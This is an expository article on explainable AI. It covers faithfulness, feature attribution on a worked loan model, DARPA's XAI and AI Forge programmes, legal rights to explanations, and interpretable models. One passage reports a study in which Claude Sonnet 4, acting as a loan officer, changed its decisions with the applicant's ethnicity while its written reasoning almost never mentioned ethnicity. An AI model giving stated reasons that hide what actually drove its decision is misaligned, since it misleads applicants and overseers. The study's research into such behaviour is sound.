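# Explanation methods for machine learning models and how they are evaluated

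## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that studies why a trained model gave a particular output. A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using a procedure that a computer has fitted to examples, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that a person wrote. In a large model, the fitted procedure consists of millions or billions of numbers, and even the people who trained it cannot find the reason for an output by reading them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce explanations, which can be any statement, list of numbers, picture or example offered as the reason for an output. They have also developed tests of these explanations, because they can be wrong.

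Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications and rejects one. The applicant wants to know why, and probably wants even more to know how to get approved next time. The developer who maintains the model wants to know whether the rejection was a mistake and, if so, which input or training data caused it. An auditor may have no interest in this applicant, but needs to find out how the model treats applicants in general and whether that breaks the law. A good explanation for one of these people can be nearly useless to another. If the bank shows that this applicant needed to own a home to be approved, the auditor still doesn't know how the model handled the other ten thousand applications.

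*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM, works through a lending case of this kind and adds a loan officer and a bank executive. The loan officer, checking the model's recommendation, might want to see similar past applicants who got their loans, while the executive might want a simplified picture of the whole model. The team found no single approach that always worked best, so their software toolkit includes eight algorithms.

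Interviews with designers support the same conclusion. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes a study in which 20 designers listed what users ask about 16 machine learning applications. The study produced a bank of more than 50 questions in nine groups. Five groups are about a single output: why the model produced it, why it didn't produce a different one, what would have to change to get a different one, what could change without affecting it, and what would happen if the input were different. A sixth covers how the model works overall. The last three cover how accurate the model is, what data it learned from, and what users can do with the output. These have little to do with the model's reasoning, and even a perfect explanation of one decision would tell a user little about how often the model is wrong.

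A legally sufficient explanation can tell an applicant less than they want to know. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation. This tells the applicant little about why they were refused and only implies what they would have to change.

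### A loan model small enough to check

It helps to have a model whose workings are fully known, so that anyone can compare an explanation with the truth. Take an invented one with three features. A feature is one input variable; in other models it might be a pixel or a word. Here the features are J (a steady job), H (home ownership) and D (a recent default on a debt), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model computes a score, the number attached to the output that needs explaining, in this case approval:

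$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.2J + 0.1H + 0.3JH - 0.2D$$

The bank approves applicants who score 0.5 or more. Applicant A has a steady job, no home and no recent default, so J = 1, H = 0 and D = 0. A's score is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the bank refuses the application.

Three yes-or-no features allow eight possible applicants. Only the two with both a job and a home get a loan, one without a default (0.8) and one with a default (0.6). A default lowers any applicant's score by 0.2 but never changes the decision. Two accurate explanations of the same model can therefore differ, because an explanation of the score has to include the default and an explanation of the decision can leave it out.

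The reason for a decision can also differ from what the applicant would have to change to reverse it. If applicant A had a recent default, the score would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, and the default would partly explain the low score. Clearing the default would only return the score to 0.4, which is still a refusal, while owning a home would raise it to 0.6, enough for approval, even with the default on record.

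This example illustrates most of the field's basic terms. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as A's refusal. A *global* explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as "the bank approves people who have both a job and a home". The formula is an *interpretable model*, meaning that its own form can serve as its explanation. Formulas lose this property long before they reach a million terms. For a model that wasn't built to be readable, a separate method can produce a *post hoc* explanation after training.

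One common post hoc approach is to fit a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the one under study. The job-and-home rule would work well as a surrogate for the loan model, since it matches all eight decisions, but a reader who had only the rule would not learn that defaults affect the loan model's decisions.

Methods also differ in how much access they need. Arya and colleagues separate black-box methods, which generally need only the model's outputs, from white-box methods, which need its internals. A black-box method alters the inputs and records how the outputs change. An outside auditor, or a company that rents a model over the internet, may have no other option. Eight queries cover every possible input to the loan model, but a model with thirty yes-or-no features would need over a billion, so in practice black-box methods try a sample of inputs and estimate the rest. White-box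 methods can use quantities inside a neural network, such as its gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each input value moves slightly.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can be convincing even when it is false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish two properties that many papers had conflated: *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

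A model's stated reasons can leave out a factor that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's 2025 language model, act as a loan officer and write out its reasoning before deciding. One application came from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567 who wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. The researchers submitted it twice, changing only the applicant's stated ethnicity. When the applicant was Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor, raised possible fraud, and rejected the application. When the applicant was African American, it described the same income as a strength and approved the loan. The stated reasons in both cases were about money and honesty, so a loan officer who saw only one of the answers would have little reason to doubt it.

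One flipped pair could be luck, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two tries. But over 1,490 pairs, approval was 6 percentage points more common for the version with the minority ethnicity, and in the pairs where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time. (A language model wrote the altered applications and another judged what the reasoning cited, so there is some error in both steps. It would have to be a strange error to produce this pattern by itself.)

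Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation.

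An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better by trusting the model when the highlights looked sensible and ignoring it when they didn't. This would improve appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, even though every highlight would be a false account of how the model reached its output.

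Most explanations of large models probably can't be strictly faithful, since anything short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers disagree about how to measure that degree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

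### The term that makes methods disagree

The term 0.3JH in the loan formula is an interaction. It adds 0.3 only when the applicant has both a job and a home, so the 0.3 cannot be attributed to either feature alone.

A model gives a score of 0.8 to an applicant with a job, a home and no default, and 0.2 to an applicant with none of the three. The job's contribution to the difference depends on how it is measured. Adding a job to the empty application raises the score by 0.2, while removing the job from the full application lowers it by 0.5. The 0.3 gap between these figures depends on the job and the other features together, and assigning half of it to the job makes the job's contribution 0.35. All three answers are arithmetically correct, and methods of *feature attribution* (explanations that give each feature a number for its contribution to the score) differ in which of these answers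 they give.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that if two methods handle missing features in the same way and differ only in how they credit joint effects, the whole gap between their attributions comes from interaction terms. Removing the 0.3JH term would eliminate this source of disagreement, but another remains when features are correlated. For example, if people with steady jobs tend to own homes, a method that fills in an unknown H from the whole population will get a different answer from one that fills it in from job-holders.

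One remedy is to divide the inputs into regions where the methods agree. In the loan model the natural split is by home ownership. The score is 0.2 + 0.2J − 0.2D for people without a home and 0.3 + 0.5J − 0.2D for owners. Within each group a job adds a fixed amount to the score, so the methods agree, but the model now has two explanations instead of one.

Applicant A has no home, so the interaction is inactive, but its absence still matters when explaining A's score. The contribution assigned to each feature depends on the *baseline*, the reference input against which a method measures contributions. Compared with someone who has no job, no home and no default, A's job added 0.2 and the missing home made no difference. Compared with the approved applicant at 0.8, the job made no difference, since both have one, and the missing home accounts for the entire shortfall of 0.4. An approved applicant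 seems the more natural baseline for explaining a refusal, though the model does not determine which baseline to use.

The choice of method determines which reasons an applicant sees in a refusal notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an invented case in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, while correcting either of the named reasons would remove at most 3. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant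 to check it.

Ranking factors by what fixing each one alone would achieve can also mislead lenders, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing one changes nothing, so the ranking gives no weight to either. Disagreement between explanations is also common outside invented cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods put the features in the same order.

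The main types of methods differ in the access they need and in the questions they can be used to answer. The last row covers agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving a single output.

| Family | What it takes in | What it returns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | Training data | A short rule list, tree or formula that is itself the model | How does the model decide? |
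| Global surrogates | The model's outputs on many inputs | A simpler model that imitates it | Roughly how does it behave overall? |
| Attribution by removing features | One input; outputs on altered copies of it | A number for each feature | Why this score? |
| Attribution by gradients | One input; the network's internals | A number for each feature, for images often drawn as a heat map (a saliency map) | Which parts of this input moved the score? |
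| Counterfactual explanations | One input and the outcome wanted; outputs, sometimes internals | A changed input that gets the other decision | What would have to be different? |
| Tracing to training examples | One output; the training data, usually internals | The training cases that most affected the output | What did the model learn this from? |
| Concepts and internal features | The network's internals; often examples of a concept | Patterns inside the network that people can name, and their effects | What has the network picked up, and does it use it? |
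| Explanations in words | The input and a language model's own text | Sentences giving reasons | Why, in plain language? |
| Explanations of agents | The agent, or records of its states, actions and rewards | Reasons for an action, or a summary of behaviour | Why this action now, and what will it do next? |

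## The research programmes and laws behind explainable AI

Researchers were building programs that could explain their reasoning long before the term "explainable AI" existed. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections using several hundred hand-written if-then rules. When MYCIN asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would print which rule needed that fact and what the rule would conclude. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that experts and non-experts would be more likely to accept a program that could do this.

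MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they showed the rule the program was using, but they were not always helpful. For example, one rule recommended pairing the drug carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside without giving the reason, which is that the two work better together against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. MYCIN gave the same explanation to specialists, who would know the reason, and to students, who might not.

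Rule-based systems were also expensive to build and worked poorly on complex real cases. Learned models such as random forests and neural networks later overtook them. These models made better predictions but contained no written rules to print.

### DARPA's XAI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had helped pay for the work on MYCIN's explanations. In August 2016 it called for proposals to make learned models explainable, and the resulting programme, XAI, ran from May 2017 to 2021.

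DARPA's XAI programme was for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to believe a computer's recommendation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, listed the questions these users would ask, including "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" Gunning, who created the programme, expected eight to twelve development teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven, which would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years at those rates, though actual spending may have been different.

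*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) sets out the three strategies DARPA envisaged. *Deep explanation* meant changing a neural network, or training a second one alongside it, to produce reasons as well as outputs. For example, the team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could justify calling an object a bicycle by pointing to both. *Interpretable models* meant learning a readable model in the first place, and *model induction* meant fitting a surrogate to a finished black box. DARPA wanted a range of options because it assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to read, an assumption that other researchers dispute.

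The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a model picks out events of interest in large amounts of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which findings to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, a system such as a simulated drone learns how to carry out missions, and an operator decides which future missions to give it. Three teams worked on both problems, five only on analytics and three only on autonomy. Seven of the eleven were based at universities (Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers). The other four were Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN.

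A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey, who had co-written the MYCIN paper forty years earlier, lists himself as a member of the team in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. It planned to have people do a task under four conditions: with the explainable system and all its explanations, with only some of the explanations, with none of them, and with the best available system that was not built to explain anything. If people did better with the explainable system than with the conventional one, the cause might be a better model. The condition without explanations is important because it would separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model.

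The evaluators planned to measure whether users were satisfied, whether they understood the system well enough to predict its behaviour, whether they did the task better, and whether they knew when to trust the system. They would also check each explanation against a list of criteria for good explanations. None of these measures directly tests faithfulness. A convincing but wrong explanation could score well on satisfaction and, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights suggests, on trust too.

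### What changed during the programme

The main account of how XAI turned out comes from people who had run the programme or worked for it. The programme's two successive managers, David Gunning and Matt Turek, published this retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters* in 2021 with Eric Vorm, who led the evaluation, and Jennifer Wang, a DARPA contractor.

Every team was originally meant to spend the second half of the programme on common test problems defined by the evaluator. DARPA dropped this plan after concluding that it would learn more from a variety of approaches across many subjects. This gave the programme breadth but made the results hard to compare. If one team's explanations helped people answer questions about photographs and another's helped them follow a strategy game, those results don't show which method was better.

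The psychology team was supposed to deliver a computational model of explanation, software that would predict how good an explanation was and how well it would work. Such a model could have saved developers from running an experiment for every design. The retrospective calls this goal "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which set out the steps between a user receiving an explanation and relying on the system appropriately, and show what to measure at each step. These models do not predict whether a particular explanation will succeed.

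Because there were no common problems to score, Vorm's team built an explanation scoring system to grade the user studies. It covered the task, the subject area, the explanations and their interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and how the researchers collected and analysed their data. A high grade meant that a team had designed a sound experiment, whether or not its explanations had helped anyone.

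About 12,700 people took part in these studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, about 85%, worked through it alone, many on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. DARPA started the programme with analysts and drone operators in mind, and it is unclear how far evidence drawn mostly from unsupervised participants carries over to trained professionals.

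The retrospective concludes that no explanation method suits everyone, that user studies are still the best test, and that the field needs agreed measures of whether an explanation works. It also reports some evidence that training a model to explain itself can make it more accurate, perhaps because explanations give it more to learn from. In one Berkeley study, letting users give the system advice raised their trust more than explanations alone did. The retrospective gives no combined estimate of how much explanations helped, which would have been difficult to calculate because the studies didn't share common problems.

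### A competition, a set of principles and European grants

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. Entrants received anonymised records of about 10,000 real applications for credit lines secured on homes. They had to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind on payments within two years, and explain the predictions. A team from IBM Research won with a short set of logical rules, and a Duke University team received a separate award for a model that people could also read directly. Researchers still use the FICO data to test new methods, which is one reason so many examples in this field involve loans.

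The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took on the question of what an explanation should achieve. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, in NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), proposed that a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs;
- make them understandable to the people who will use them;
- make them correctly reflect how it produced the output;
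- operate only in conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

The second principle is close to plausibility and the third to faithfulness, and separating them lets an assessor pass a system on one and fail it on the other. The fourth covers cases where no explanation would help. For example, a bird classifier given a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird, because a convincing explanation of why the apple is a robin would mislead the user. The principles are not binding, and NIST set no minimum score for any of them. Phillips and colleagues also applied the principles to people and found that human accounts of their own decisions often fail the third.

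European funders mostly supported explanation research through individual grants and doctoral training. From 2019 the European Research Council funded a project on explaining automated decisions, led by the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti, and an EU training network called NL4XAI took on eleven doctoral researchers to work on explanations in ordinary language. In 2021 the German Research Foundation began funding a centre at Paderborn and Bielefeld that treats explanation as a conversation in which the person asking helps to shape the answer, which is not possible with MYCIN or with methods that return one fixed list of numbers.

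### What governments and foundations fund now

Since 2025, much of the new money has been for research on understanding large language models, often called interpretability. In February 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of AI safety research, including work on model transparency. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research, including interpretability.

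The US government published *America's AI Action Plan* in the same month. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, the plan stated that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It directed DARPA to lead a new programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. The agencies launched the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026, after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

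DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out five interpretability challenges. Two are about AI agents and failures that develop over many steps. A third is to build systems that automatically generate explanations for different users, with continuous checks against "fluent but unfaithful narratives". Another is to make testable claims about which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, since many current methods show only that a feature and an output are correlated. XAI's measures focused on the user, so this changes what DARPA wants researchers to prove.

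AI Forge also works on a much shorter timetable. In a letter titled *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the programme's manager, Marge (2026), described projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. By late August 2026 that round had closed to applicants and 129 institutions had joined, but no project was under way.

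It is also unclear how much access the researchers will get. AI Forge promises universities the use of frontier companies' models, and first-round applicants are asked to estimate how many model credits they need. Credits usually buy a model's outputs, but tracing its internal mechanisms requires access to the model itself. Teams studying what causes those outputs may therefore have to use openly released models instead.

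### Legal duties to give reasons

The oldest of the main legal duties comes from American lending law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it can give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, but it cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

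The same interpretation describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose the reasons, each using a different baseline. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The lender may also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in a traditional scorecard. A lender using the loan model from the first section would have to divide the joint effect of job and home between the two before it could rank the factors, and the rules do not specify how.

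The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The law also left a loophole, because a credit agency could say that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

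In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the agency claimed that the details were a trade secret, it would have to give them to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

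The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For applicant A, the bank could say in one sentence that it would have approved the application if A had owned a home. A counterfactual explanation like this omits most of the formula but would probably be more useful to A. But the court also asked for the principles "actually applied", which seems to rule out a plausible explanation from a surrogate model that reaches the same answer in a different way. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

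Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system can ask the organisation that used it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

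Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier, postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, but it does not seem to have postponed Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that all remaining provisions apply from the original August date unless the Omnibus postponed them. The Commission proposed postponing three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

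The right may still be hard to use before December 2027. The rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the three sections that the Commission proposed to postpone, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems yet and owes no explanation. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Both readings are reasonable, and a court may have to decide. Applicants might also not know to ask for an explanation, because the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

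The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, may matter sooner for many borrowers. It lets consumers ask a lender for a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involved automated processing of their data, including the logic and risks of that processing.

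## Models simple enough to read directly

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to the model. It can still be too long to follow, and a model simple enough to have a short explanation can predict badly.

### Trees, rule lists and scorecards

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. For example, a tree with only two questions could decide loan applications. Applicants without a steady job are refused, and those with one get a loan only if they own a home.

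CART, a tree-building program that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, works greedily. It picks the question that best separates the outcomes, splits the data, and repeats the process on each part. This can miss good trees. Suppose a bank approved people who had a job or a home but not both, and all four combinations were equally common. Neither question alone would separate approvals from refusals, but the two together would do so perfectly. Newer programs optimise the whole tree. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that they can find small, accurate trees within minutes, even for large datasets.

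A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example built from Florida criminal records by an algorithm called CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

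$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, a rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems that rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. But the penalty on length can hurt small groups. If only 0.5% of the bank's applicants had both a job and a home, the best list with λ at 0.01 would have no rules and would refuse everyone.

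An integer scoring system adds up small whole numbers, so people can use it with a pencil. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. The RiskSLIM algorithm chooses the features and points from data, balancing the accuracy of the predicted risks against the number of features. Rudin shows a five-line example that predicts arrest within three years of release. It includes a point for two or more prior arrests, a point for being 18 to 24 on release, and minus one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with exactly two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 73.1%. The predicted risk is 50% for a score of 1 and 88.1% for a score of 3, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

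A scoring system for the loan model could give one point for a job and one for a home, with a pass mark of two. It would get all eight decisions right but could not reproduce the model's scores, because job and home interact in the model.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(\text{prediction}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

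Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is the curve for one feature, and g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds when the prediction is a probability. On this scale, the prediction is β₀ plus the height of each curve at the person's own values. In the model of pneumonia deaths in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), age contributes −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those of 85 and over. That gap of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. In a purely additive model this would hold for every patient, but this one also includes terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which can raise or lower the effect of age.

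The loan model doesn't work this way. A job adds 0.2 to the score of someone without a home and 0.5 to the score of a homeowner, and no single curve for J can do both. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the closest additive model (by squared error) is

$$\text{score} \approx 0.125 + 0.35J + 0.25H - 0.2D$$

which is wrong by 0.075 for every applicant.

Adding a term for a pair of features, f(J, H), fixes this. Caruana and colleagues call a GAM with pairwise terms a GA²M. In the loan model, the pairwise term is a table with four entries. It adds 0.075 for applicants who have both a job and a home or neither, and subtracts 0.075 for those who have only one. Applicant A, who has a job but no home, then scores 0.125 + 0.35 − 0.075 = 0.4, which is correct.

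The original formula, with its 0.3JH term, is also a GA²M and gives every applicant the same score as the new version. But the number beside the job feature is 0.2 in the original and 0.35 in the new version. So even in a fully readable model, the number beside a feature can mislead anyone who doesn't also read the pairwise terms that include it.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular way to fit these models. It starts with a constant prediction, fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using one feature, and adds a fraction of that tree to the model. It repeats this step for each feature in turn, cycling through them all many times. The small trees for a feature such as age add up to that feature's curve. Once the single-feature curves are finished, the EBM ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each pair could remove, and adds the best few. Krishnamoorthy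 (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, warns that this ranking can overlook pairs whose features matter only in combination.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive model in which each input has a straight-line effect. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

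The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home the people who most needed that care.

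The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else in the networks might need correcting. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA²M to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model had 46 single-feature curves and 10 pairwise terms, which the team's procedure chose from 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data, so the readable model roughly matched them.

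The asthma pattern was plainly visible in the new model, and the team could remove it by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing the curves. According to a later talk summary, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, heart disease was another false protective factor, and the 1990s rules had included nothing about it or chest pain.

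People could not tell from the model alone which patterns were dangerous; they needed medical knowledge. Whether a pattern was dangerous also depended on what the model was for. In his slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired version a good model for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

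Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, the person reading it can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

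A surrogate can also match the original model's predictions while relying on different features. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simple model could have relied on race even if COMPAS did not.

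She also points out that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If each has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The three-rule list from CORELS uses only age, sex and prior offences, and its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that use black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. She doubts that companies would do this voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for each prediction from a list of three rules.

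Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest against surrogates, which imitate a whole model. Some explanations cover much less. "The bank would have approved applicant A with a home" is exactly true of the loan model, though it could not replace the model. Rudin has separate objections to such explanations, including that the smallest change needed to alter a decision may differ from one person to another.

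### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Rudin's proposals would have little effect if interpretable models were usually less accurate. In 2001 Breiman thought they were, and DARPA made the same assumption when it started its XAI programme. But Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers now use the term *Rashomon set* for all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error.

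Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) use this effect in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* to argue that simple, accurate models should be common. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one whose predictions differ from its own by no more than some small distance. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of that radius around a complex model, it also contains the simple model. If it contains four such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

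Noisy data tends to make the Rashomon set larger. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict both correctly from those records. On such data, complex models gain little from their extra detail and may fit chance patterns in the training data. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), described this in his reply to Breiman. His models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 features, and one of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

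The argument is conditional and doesn't prove that every problem has a simple model near each good complex one. A mathematically simple model may also still be hard for people to read or for a program to find. A large Rashomon set also makes it less clear why an applicant was refused, since two equally accurate models may refuse the same person for different reasons, and the lender chooses which to use.

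### How much accuracy readable models give up

Recent comparisons on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) mostly support Rudin when the black boxes tested are older types. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Krishnamoorthy compared a new, more compact interpretable method with gradient-boosted ensembles, which are black boxes that combine many decision trees. On 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic, the new method's mean AUC was within 0.014 of the ensembles', and EBM did slightly better than the new method.

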